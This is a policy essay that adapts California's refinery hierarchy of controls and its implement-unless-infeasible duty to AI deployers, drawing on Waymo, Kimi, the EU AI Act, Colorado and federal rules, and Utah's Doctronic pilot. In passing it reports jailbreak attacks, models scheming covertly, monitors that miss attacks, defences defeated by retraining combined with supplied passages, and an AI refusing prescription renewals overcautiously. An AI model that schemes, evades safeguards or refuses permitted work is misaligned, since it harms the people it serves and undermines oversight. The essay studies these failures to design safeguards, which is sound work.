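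Filtering does not guarantee slow relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that a model can contain nothing from the excluded data and still be easy to retrain. Developers therefore have to test each model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) offers a useful measure, the amount of computation needed to recover the lost ability.

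A change can be permanent in the refinery sense even if it is reversible. A refinery could replace chromium steel with carbon steel, but this would take deliberate work and a shutdown. Filtering meets a similar standard if retraining is expensive or the deployer cannot do it.

The "inseparable" half of the test is harder to pass. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A deployer could therefore undo the protection by connecting such a model to web search, without changing the model itself.

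Filtering therefore deserves to rank as second order for dangerous knowledge, provided the system cannot look the material up. Critics could reasonably rank it lower for an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download, because an attacker controls both the retraining and the search tool. Filtering does not deserve that rank for harmful tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can produce without precise knowledge and which O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering seemed unable to prevent.

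### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests. The model usually keeps the dangerous knowledge, even though this safeguard looks inseparable from the model because training changes the model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the argument that such training often adds only a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

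Refusal training is best classed as an active safeguard because the model has to recognise a dangerous request and respond correctly, much as a high-level switch has to detect the rising level in a tank and stop the pump. If the model doesn't recognise the request, the dangerous ability is still available.

Others would rank refusal training differently. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes refusal as an "intrinsic" limit on a system, along with being incapable of harm, and puts access restrictions in a separate category, "control". Someone who accepted that grouping might call refusal training second order. A sceptic might compare it to training an employee and call it procedural.

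The evidence doesn't support the highest of these ranks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The total doesn't measure how often attacks work, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when British and American government testers asked it to.

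Training can still reduce a risk considerably. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, that cut the rate at which models schemed, or covertly pursued their own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A tenfold reduction may improve safety more than a badly chosen second order measure. An AI ranking, like the refinery one, could therefore place a less effective measure above a more effective one.

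### Withholding a tool that a setting could restore

A company could keep its payments agent from accessing the bank by never creating the connection, or by creating it and switching it off in a menu. On a normal day the two have the same effect, so a deployer might reasonably ask why they should rank differently.

A control's rank depends on how easily someone in a hurry could undo it. If an administrator can restore an AI system's connection to a bank with a click, the protection depends on a policy against doing so, which makes it procedural, like an instruction to keep a large tank half full. If only the bank can restore the connection, after a written request, the control is closer to passive. If the connection does not exist and engineers would have to build it, the control is a second-order inherent safety measure.

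People can also defeat a setting by accident. Wayne, a programmer, tried applying the hierarchy of controls to an outage from early in Wayne's career. With a live system and a development copy open side by side, Wayne ran the wrong query in the live window. A warning on the screen might have helped, but a computer with no open connection to the live system would have made the mistake harmless.

Commercial AI services often adjust safeguards to the customer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that providers could apply some safeguards to new anonymous accounts and remove them for business customers. That may be sensible, since a known customer is easier to hold responsible. But a safeguard that a provider can lift for one account is separable from the model, so it should not count as inherent safety. Such a setting also gives little protection if the agent has administrator rights,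 because the agent could change it.

### Limiting where a system operates

In the clearest recent example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo had already operated under restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May. The new ban lasts until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

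While the restriction holds, no Waymo car can hit a road crew on a California freeway. This resembles a first order measure, but the car and its software are unchanged, and the company could send it back onto freeways as soon as the department agrees. The limit is passive if the route-planning software excludes freeways from every trip, and procedural if employees have to remember to exclude them. A slow vehicle built only for a fenced site would more plausibly count as a second order measure, because it could not drive on a freeway without a redesign.

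Some engineers might rank such limits higher. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) reports that industrial safety standards suggest restricting where critical machine-learning functions operate, because the technology is not yet ready for unrestricted use.

Waymo's year also offers some support for the hierarchy. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already halted freeway rides once in 2026. It resumed them with corrections in place, and its cars entered closures again. Keeping a car off the freeway works even if the car cannot recognise a closure. One company's experience is limited evidence, but the ranking is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

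### Monitors, reviewers and combined defences

The reliability of an active safeguard depends on how easily it can detect the danger. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) describes filters that enforce physical constraints on a robot as it moves. These filters can apply definite limits because speed and distance are measurable. The paper also finds that methods that infer what people want cannot provide hard guarantees, because human intentions are ambiguous and change. A monitor that must decide whether an email is manipulative has much the same problem.

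Ziosi and colleagues also point out that monitoring mainly detects problems. It reduces harm only if an alert leads to a timely response, so a monitor does little good if nobody reads its alerts.

Human review can fail if people trust the system they are checking, and it may get harder as AI takes on more difficult work. Ziosi and colleagues note that even experts struggle to find weaknesses in complex code or errors in advanced proofs. An employee can compare an invoice with an order in a minute, but checking a thousand lines of code may take longer than writing them. Because reviewers' success depends on the task, a deployer should measure it by inserting known errors, just as a refinery should use its own failure rates.

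The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that layers of flawed techniques can offer much stronger protection than any one of them. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering combined with *circuit breaking*, a form of training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. Circuit breaking made up for one weakness of filtering by stopping the models from using dangerous passages supplied to them. But every defence failed against an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages.

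That result makes it risky to multiply failure rates, as refineries do for independent safeguards, because an attacker, unlike corrosion, can search for the combination of conditions that would defeat every safeguard.

### When the capability is also the hazard

The main objection to ranking AI controls is that the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. A model that can find weaknesses in its owner's software so they can be fixed can also find weaknesses to attack in other people's software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as offensive hacking and defensive security.

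Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, which it announced in October 2026. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks but tried to keep general coding skill, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It then measured how often models could find and exploit flaws in software:

| Model | Tasks solved |
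|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals lowered the model's solve rate by 9.5 percentage points, or roughly one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. By type, the removals look like a second order measure, since they reduce a hazardous ability inside the model. But their effect was modest, and the improvement between versions was about five times as large.

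Medical knowledge was much easier to remove in Rathi and Radford's experiments. One likely reason is that answering medical questions requires specific facts, whereas much of hacking is skilled programming used for a bad purpose. A developer that removed enough to make the model harmless might also have made it poor at programming. Moonshot argued that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

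The objection is serious, but refineries face a version of it. The rule lets them keep making petrol, which is useful because it burns, but requires them to look for ways to handle it at lower pressure or in smaller amounts. Similarly, a deployer can leave a system's ability intact and reduce what the system can do with it. For example, a company that wants an agent to find flaws in the company's own code can give the agent a copy of that code and no internet connection. The agent would be almost as useful for that task and would have almost no opportunity to attack others.

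Separating the two is harder when the task requires broad access. A personal assistant, for example, is of little use if it can't read email or spend money. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution for dangerous knowledge: a provider could leave it out of the model and let only trusted users connect a database containing it. The provider would then have to decide whom to trust, so for those users the safeguard would be procedural.

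Choosing a narrower model avoids the problem if the task does not need a general one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, and notes that tasks very often do not require the most intelligent systems available. A robotic lawnmower has a lot of autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A team should be careful not to confuse a narrow model with a weak one, because a cheap model that misreads invoices could cause more wrong payments than the capable one it replaced.

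### When removing the AI brings back human error

When a deployer removes an AI system, people usually take over the work, and they make mistakes too. Suppose a company's driverless cars had 20 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Replacing all the cars with human drivers would eliminate the hazard of driverless software but cause 80 more injury crashes over that distance.

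Even figures like these would not show that the freeway restriction on Waymo was a mistake. An average over all driving may hide a high risk in construction zones, where the potential victims are workers on foot. AI failures can also repeat quickly because many copies share the same software. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, whereas a human driver's error would not normally spread to two other cars. The department chose a limited measure that addressed the place where Waymo's cars had failed and let them keep driving on city streets.

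There is little evidence to settle such comparisons. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's dangers to workers, found that the literature on how well controls work was sparse and relied mostly on opinion and experience. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of risk controls in healthcare, notes that hierarchies rank controls by their *presumed* effectiveness. Decades of accident reports make that presumption reasonable for pipes, but AI deployers have much less experience to rely on.

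If nobody knows how often a monitor will miss an attack, a deployer has good reason to prefer a measure that does not depend on the monitor. That argument is strongest for removing permissions and connections, which a deployer can often do without losing much, and weakest for removing the whole system, where the team can measure how well people did the job before and how well the AI does it now. If people did it worse, removing the system would not be the safest option, even though it would eliminate the hazard the team was asked to analyse.

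## Which AI deployers would owe the duty and what the law already asks of them

California's duty applies to 11 refineries, whose owners control their own pipes, tanks and valves. AI deployers are far more numerous, and most rent a model they cannot alter. A law that imposed a similar duty on them would have to specify which deployers it covered and which measures each was responsible for.

### What a deployer can decide

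Suppose an employer rents a service that uses AI to rank job applicants. The employer and the developer control different things:

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Whether to use AI for the task at all | Employer |
| Which product to use | Employer, from those on sale |
| What information about applicants the tool receives | Employer |
| Whether the tool can reject people or only rank them | Employer, if the product allows both |
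| Who checks the ranking, and how | Employer |
| What material the model learned from | Developer |
| How the developer trains the model to behave | Developer |
| When a new version replaces the old one | Developer, unless the contract fixes the version |

The employer controls most of the measures at the top of the AI ranking, since it can do without the tool, buy a narrower one or withhold permissions. A refinery cannot stop handling oil, but most employers chose between applicants without AI until recently and could do so again.

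A deployer can test a model it rents. OMB, the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to test their most consequential AI systems even if they have no access to the underlying model. They can send it queries and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. An employer could learn this way that its tool gives lower scores to people with career breaks. It would be less likely to find a fault that appears once in a million queries, and it could not change the model to fix either fault.

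Updates are a bigger difficulty because a developer can replace a rented model without the deployer doing anything, whereas a refinery's pipes stay the same alloy until someone replaces them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's new AI law, requires developers to tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. Without that notice, a deployer would not know that a major change had happened and that it needed a new hazard analysis.

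### Dividing the duty

If the law put the whole duty on deployers, they would rightly reject every recommendation to alter the model as infeasible. Putting it all on developers would leave nobody responsible for letting a hiring tool reject applicants by itself. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that an employer is using it for hiring.

It makes more sense for each party to answer for what it controls. Colorado's law takes this approach to disclosure and liability. A developer must describe a tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and limitations, and explain how to monitor it and review its output. If someone proves unlawful discrimination, the court divides fault between the developer and deployer according to each one's part in the discrimination. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids most contract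 terms that would protect either party from liability for its own discrimination. Without that rule, a large vendor could make its small customers take all the blame.

Even a careful division of duties between developers and deployers can leave gaps. Suppose an employer adapts a general model in-house to rank applicants. Under Colorado's definitions, the company that made the model is not the developer of the adapted tool, because the employer changed the model's intended use. The employer does not seem to be a developer either, because it uses the tool only internally. It still has a deployer's duties, but nobody has to write the documentation required of a developer.

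Another gap concerns measures that need action from both the employer and the developer. An employer's team might recommend a version of the tool that cannot search the web, but the developer might not sell one. If a competitor does, the employer can switch, so the measure is probably feasible. If nobody does, the law could require the employer to pass the recommendation on and the developer to answer it in writing. One small customer would have little influence, but a developer would find it harder to dismiss the same request from hundreds of customers.

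Businesses object that deployers know too little about their suppliers to carry such duties. Colorado's draft rules would presume that a deployer knows where its vendor gets personal data, including from brokers further up the chain. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) called the disclosure requirement "operationally infeasible" for deployers with complex supply chains. The Chamber wanted the rules to require deployers to name, at most, their direct source.

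The Chamber is probably right about what most deployers know today, and a small firm cannot force a large vendor to tell it more. But deployers know little partly because they have bought products without insisting on the information. If ignorance always excused them, deployers would owe the fewest duties when using products from the vendors that disclose the least. A fairer rule might excuse a deployer that asked its vendor and got no answer, as long as no comparable vendor would have given one.

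### Which uses to cover

Lawmakers have limited AI laws by use, severity of harm, autonomy and size, and each limit misses something.

Colorado's law covers only tools that influence decisions about a person's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. It applies to the hiring tool but not to an agent that pays suppliers' invoices or one that could delete a hospital's records by mistake, because neither paying an invoice nor deleting records is a decision about anyone's access to those things.

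California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, focuses on severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold would probably have excluded the Richmond fire. A company would also have to predict how bad an accident could be to know whether it must do the analysis, even though the analysis is partly meant to produce that prediction.

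Other California rules, made under the state's privacy law, apply depending on the system's autonomy and the company's size. They start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if a system replaces human decision-making. A company is exempt if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. A refinery-style duty with this limit would fail its purpose, because a deployer could avoid considering better controls by adding a human reviewer, the lowest-ranked kind of control.

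The same rules exclude businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue, unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A business's size is easy to check but doesn't reliably show how much harm its AI could do. A five-person company could put an AI agent in charge of a town's water pumps, while a large retailer might use AI only to write product descriptions. Colorado's law has no size limit and also covers nonprofits.

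These tests can give different answers about the same decision. Suppose a manager reads an AI ranking of applicants, checks their CVs and hires the person at the top:

- California's privacy rules would not apply, because the manager made the decision.
- A federal agency could also treat the tool as exempt from OMB's risk requirements. The federal personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI output is generally not the "principal basis" for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).
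- Colorado's draft rules would presume that the tool influenced the decision, because the manager read its output and the result agreed with it. The employer could rebut this by showing that the manager had reviewed the evidence independently.

Crenshaw complained that Colorado's presumption penalises accuracy, since a careful manager will often agree with a good tool. That is a fair criticism of judging one decision at a time, but a thousand decisions would be more informative. If the manager never disagreed with the tool in all of them, the employer would need good evidence that the reviews were real. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raised the opposite concern about the federal advice, that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job even if it does not make the decision.

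A better limit would be the harm a system could do, through failure or misuse, before anyone could stop it. The law could presume that certain uses qualify and let deployers rebut this in writing. OMB's list of presumed uses would be a good start because it includes moving robots, traffic control and medical diagnosis as well as hiring and benefits. This test would exempt deployers who removed permissions until the system could do little damage, which the duty should encourage.

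### How many inspectors it would take

Nobody knows how many AI uses such a duty would cover, but federal agencies' counts give a rough sense of scale. Agencies reported 3,611 uses in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026), and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). These counts are uncertain. NASA's rose by roughly 2,260 per cent to 425, and a Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that the government-wide rise probably reflected both better reporting and new uses.

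Assume that one inspector can review 40 uses a year, a little under one a week. Reviewing each use once a year would then require:

| Uses to review | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|
| 90 (high-impact uses in operation at the Department of Veterans Affairs) | 2 |
| 1,818 (all deployed or piloted federal uses) | 45 |
| 10,000 (an invented figure for one state) | 250 |

The assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of five. If an inspector could review 200 uses a year, the figure in the last row would fall to 50 inspectors, which is still five times the number California had for all its refineries in 2017.

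Colorado has planned for far less staff time. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) budgeted for two-fifths of one lawyer's time for a year to write the rules, and no additional staff after that. If the state kept that lawyer for the same hours to do inspections, the lawyer could review 16 uses a year.

The attorney general's office instead expects to investigate complaints. This works for a rejected job applicant, who will receive a notice and may suspect that something went wrong. But nobody outside the company will hear about an agent that nearly pays a fraudster, so enforcement of a duty to prevent accidents cannot depend on complaints from victims.

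Inspectors could save time by reviewing widely used products once. If 10,000 deployers used 100 products between them, two or three inspectors could review every product each year. They would still have to check a sample of deployers, because one company might let a product send payments while another only let it read invoices.

Publication can also help. Federal agencies must publish their lists of AI uses, so FedScoop reporters could compare old and new versions and find tools that agencies had moved out of the high-impact category (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Refinery neighbours cannot make the same comparison with hazard analyses of existing equipment.

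### What existing law requires

Several laws and policies already contain parts of the refinery duty. This was their position in December 2026:

| Rule | Who must act | What excuses inaction | Who sees the reasons | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems | Technical infeasibility, or an acceptable remaining risk | Regulators, if they ask | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
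| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | For some duties, lack of control over the data or logs | The supplier and regulator, if the deployer finds a risk | Same dates |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | No excuse needed for measures the developer never promised | The public sees the promises | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | For human review, that it is not commercially reasonable | The attorney general, in an investigation | Starts January 2027; a court order has blocked enforcement |
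| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | A written waiver on one of two grounds | OMB, and the public in summary | In force |

#### The European Union

Article 9 of the AI Act ranks risk-reduction measures much as the refinery rule does. A developer, which the Act calls a provider, must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

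The Act requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable, so a developer can argue that its product is already safe enough. Cal OES refused to allow refineries that argument. The Act's phrase "technically feasible" does look stricter than California's definition of feasible, which also lets refineries consider economic and social factors.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Deployers who have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but they don't have to include workers on a safety team.

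The duty to follow instructions is strict. If a developer's instructions forbid connecting a system to a bank, the deployer cannot refuse because of cost, or for any other reason a refinery could give for rejecting a recommendation. In effect, the developer makes the recommendations and the deployer has to accept them. But a developer wants to sell its product and has little reason to write instructions that make the product less useful, and Article 26 doesn't require most deployers to look for safer options themselves.

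Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

#### California and Colorado

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must report serious incidents to Cal OES. Because a developer chooses what to promise, it can avoid a costly measure by leaving it out of the plan. The law covers risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, but it places no duties on a company that only rents a model.

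Colorado has moved away from a refinery-style duty. Its 2024 law would have required deployers to manage risks and assess the impact of their systems. Businesses criticised those requirements as too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law relies mainly on disclosure. Deployers must tell people that they use AI in a covered decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the AI's role within 30 days and offer a way to correct wrong data.

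They must also offer human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer could therefore argue that reviewing every rejected application would cost too much, and the law doesn't specifically require it to put that argument in writing. The refinery rule treats cost in nearly the opposite way, barring refusals based on cost alone.

Enforcement is uncertain too. In April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the 2024 law or any amendment to it until the state finished its rules and the court ruled in a case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The order was still blocking enforcement in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that the rules were then still a draft and that business groups were asking for more time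 to comply. Once enforcement begins, a violation can cost up to $20,000, but until 2030 most companies will first get 60 days to correct it.

#### The federal memorandum

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, comes closest to the refinery duty. When a federal agency uses AI output as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, it must follow seven minimum practices, including testing before use, a written impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that does not follow them must safely stop using the AI.

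The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice only by finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew it every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Unlike a refinery, which does not have to publish its refusals, the agency must also publish a summary of its reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

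The memorandum's default is also stricter than the refinery rule's. A refinery that misses a deadline can keep operating with interim safeguards, whereas an agency must switch the system off or obtain a waiver. Shutdown is easier to demand of AI, because an agency can often return to its old procedure the next day. The exception for pilot programmes could weaken the requirement, since the memorandum limits them to a small scale and short duration without defining either.

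Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance records for its 90 high-impact uses in operation and withdrew four others or returned them to an earlier stage. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.

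Strict grounds for refusal have little effect if an agency can decide that the duty doesn't apply. The Energy Department reclassified two office assistants as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well have been correct, but reclassifying a tool removes all seven requirements, while a waiver removes only those it names and must be renewed every year. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact, so it didn't need one.

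The memorandum covers only federal agencies, exempts the intelligence services from these practices, and sets no fines. A later administration could replace it, as this administration replaced its predecessor's memorandum. The memorandum also does not rank controls as Article 9 does, so an agency can meet the oversight requirement with a human reviewer and never consider a narrower tool.

Its most important omission is a duty to carry out the impact assessment's recommendations. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must receive that person's comments. But if the reviewer recommends cutting the system's access to personal records, the official can accept the risk and leave the access unchanged.

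## An implement-unless-infeasible duty for AI written out and worked through

A duty modelled on the refinery rule would not let a federal agency simply accept a risk that its reviewer wanted reduced. The agency would have to carry out the recommendation or show that one of a few grounds for refusal applied. For any deployer the law covered, the duty could consist of ten clauses:

1. The deployer must analyse hazards and controls before it first uses an AI system, adopts a new model version, gives the system wider permissions or a new task, or changes its settings so that it refers fewer cases to people. It must repeat the analysis every year, and within 30 days of a serious incident or near miss. For a new version, a test against limits the team has already set is enough if the system stays within them.
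2. The team must include someone who currently does the work, someone who understands the system and someone who knows the method of analysis. Employees choose the member who does the work.
3. The team must describe how each hazard could harm someone and recommend measures in the order of the five ranks. It must recommend inherent safety measures to the greatest extent feasible, then safeguards that effectively reduce the remaining risk. It need not recommend returning work to people if it shows, with figures, that this would make those affected no safer.
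4. The team must report every measure it analysed and explain why it did not recommend the ones it left out. It cannot leave one out solely because of cost. Any member can attach a separate recommendation, which the deployer must answer in writing.
5. The deployer must carry out each team recommendation unless it demonstrates in writing that the recommendation rests on a material factual error, is irrelevant to safety or is infeasible. Infeasibility cannot rest solely on cost, which includes lost revenue and a later launch.
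6. The deployer can replace an inherent safety measure only with one of equal or higher order. Any substitute must protect people at least as well as the original.
7. Before a launch or a change, the deployer must carry out or validly refuse every recommendation. For a system already in use, it has 30 days to change settings or permissions and six months for anything else. It must then test whether each measure works.
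8. Until a measure is in place, the deployer must restrict the system enough to keep people safe, following the same order of preference, or switch it off. It must keep a workable way of doing without the system.
9. The deployer must give the regulator any record on request and send it every refusal, with the team's comments, within 30 days.
10. The deployer must name one manager who is responsible for compliance and has the authority to switch the system off.

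Most of these clauses adapt text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations. The duty to explain omitted measures comes from amendments made only to the CalARP rule.

| Subject | Refinery provision | Main change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| When to analyse | New processes, major changes, major incidents and every five years | Every year, and for new versions and settings |
| Team | Includes a current operating employee | Includes someone who understands the AI system |
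| Recommendations | Five ranks in order | Counts the errors people would make without AI |
| Report | Describes the measures analysed | Stops the team omitting a measure on cost alone |
| Refusal | Three grounds | Defines lost revenue and a later launch as cost |
| Substitutes | Equal or higher order | Must also protect equally well |
| Deadlines | 30 months or the next turnaround | 30 days or six months |
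| Interim protection | "Sufficient" safeguards | Follows the ranking, with the system off if necessary |
| Records | Available on request | Refusals go to the regulator automatically |
| Manager | Refinery manager has authority and responsibility | Must be able to switch the system off |

The duty to test each measure also has a refinery precedent. When a refinery acts on an assessment of its safety culture, the assessment team must check within three years whether each action worked. The rule has no similar check for HCA recommendations, although an ineffective control on a pipe seems at least as important as an ineffective action on safety culture.

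Doctronic's AI service, which has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January 2026, already has some of these controls. The state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, includes a fixed list of medicines, monthly reports and reviews by doctors. The state can require further safeguards, but nobody has to analyse the options in order or carry out a team's recommendations.

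### How often to repeat the analysis

A refinery can wait five years between analyses because most of its pipes and vessels will still be there. If a developer replaces its model every six months, five years would cover ten models.

But requiring a full analysis for every version could be worse than requiring none. With monthly updates, a team would meet twelve times a year about much the same system and would soon start copying its last report. Critics of such duties expect this kind of paper compliance, and this requirement would encourage it.

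A shorter test for new versions avoids most of the repetition. The team would keep a set of cases with known answers, such as messages from patients who should not get a renewal, and decide in advance how many failures to allow. This resembles the operating limits that refiners wanted as the test for a major change, except that the team, not the company, sets the limits.

Some measures need no retesting. An agent with no authority to prescribe opioids cannot renew them, whichever model it uses. Deployers would therefore have a practical reason to restrict permissions rather than rely on controls that depend on how a model behaves. The yearly analysis would catch gradual changes in how people use the system. Utah's agreement also lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

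Changes to an AI system's settings matter as much as changes to its version. In Doctronic's first five months, reviewing doctors judged 31 per cent of the AI's decisions not to renew a prescription "overly cautious", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be sensible, but it would change which patients see a doctor even though the model stayed the same.

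Permissions also tend to widen. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use can quickly lead to much more AI in healthcare than anyone planned. Doctronic's agreement excluded new prescriptions. By October 2026 Utah had added a separate pilot for first prescriptions of acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Under the model clauses, a deployer could not rely on its analysis of renewals to start writing first prescriptions.

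### Who is on the team, and what it leaves out

Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw Utah's programme as of July 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards.

Clinicians reviewed the list of medicines before launch and had several removed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). But they left in flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The office proposed removing it in May, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about the list. So one practitioner on a team will not notice everything, but people who do the work know things that outsiders easily miss. For example, Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, told the Associated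 Press that patients' medical histories have often changed after six months.

A more serious objection is that managers may press the team to make only a few recommendations, as refinery managers could, because each one is binding.

Unlike the refinery rule, the model clauses bar the team as well as the deployer from ruling out a measure on cost alone. They also require reasons for each omitted measure and let a team member who is overruled attach a separate recommendation. The deployer must answer that recommendation but doesn't have to follow it, because otherwise one person could bind the whole organisation. Employees who depend on the same managers for their jobs may still not be candid, but the clauses do leave a record of the disagreement when a member attaches a recommendation.

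### Deadlines without a planned shutdown

A refinery can wait for a turnaround because some work is impossible while hot oil is flowing. A deployer can usually stop an AI system in minutes, so it has no comparable reason to wait. Its delays come from writing software, negotiating with a vendor or hiring staff.

Fixed periods are harder to avoid than a deadline set at the next model update. Engineers will be changing the system then anyway, but a deployer could put off the work by putting off the update. Thirty days should be enough to withdraw a permission, while six months, a fifth of the refinery period, allows time for new software or a new contract. If a vendor takes longer, the deployer can show that the deadline is infeasible, but the system stays restricted in the meantime.

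The refinery rule gives a company an incentive to delay, because it can keep running the equipment while it decides. Under the AI duty, a deployer that wanted to restore its system to full operation would instead have a reason to finish the work.

Utah relied on a similar restriction. When the medical board asked for the service's immediate suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This review is a reasonable interim limit, but a procedural one. The model clauses would have required the state to consider a shorter list of medicines first.

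Switching a system off also gets harder with time. A hospital that has used AI for renewals for three years may no longer have the staff to handle them itself. A deployer must therefore keep a way to operate without the system, even though idle capacity costs money.

The manager named on the form must also have actual control of the system, including the power to use the switch. In Utah, responsibility is spread among the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service, according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The prescriptions carry a doctor's name, but the state agreed not to discipline a doctor solely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

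### What "achieved in practice" means in a young field

A refinery team can point to pipes that have lasted for decades as measures "achieved in practice", but many AI controls are only a year or two old. If the phrase required a long record, deployers could dismiss nearly all of them, but if a laboratory demonstration were enough, teams would have to analyse even newly announced controls.

A workable compromise is to count a measure as technologically feasible once another organisation has used it for six months in similar real work. Such use would be evidence that the measure is possible, but not that it works well. Doctronic's fixed list of medicines would qualify, so a hospital could not claim that restricting an agent to certain drugs was technologically infeasible.

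Evidence about results takes longer. After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The regulator could publish the measures it finds in deployers' reports, with trade secrets removed. Small deployers could then look up what others do, and a team that ignored a common measure would have trouble explaining why.

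### When lost speed is only a cost

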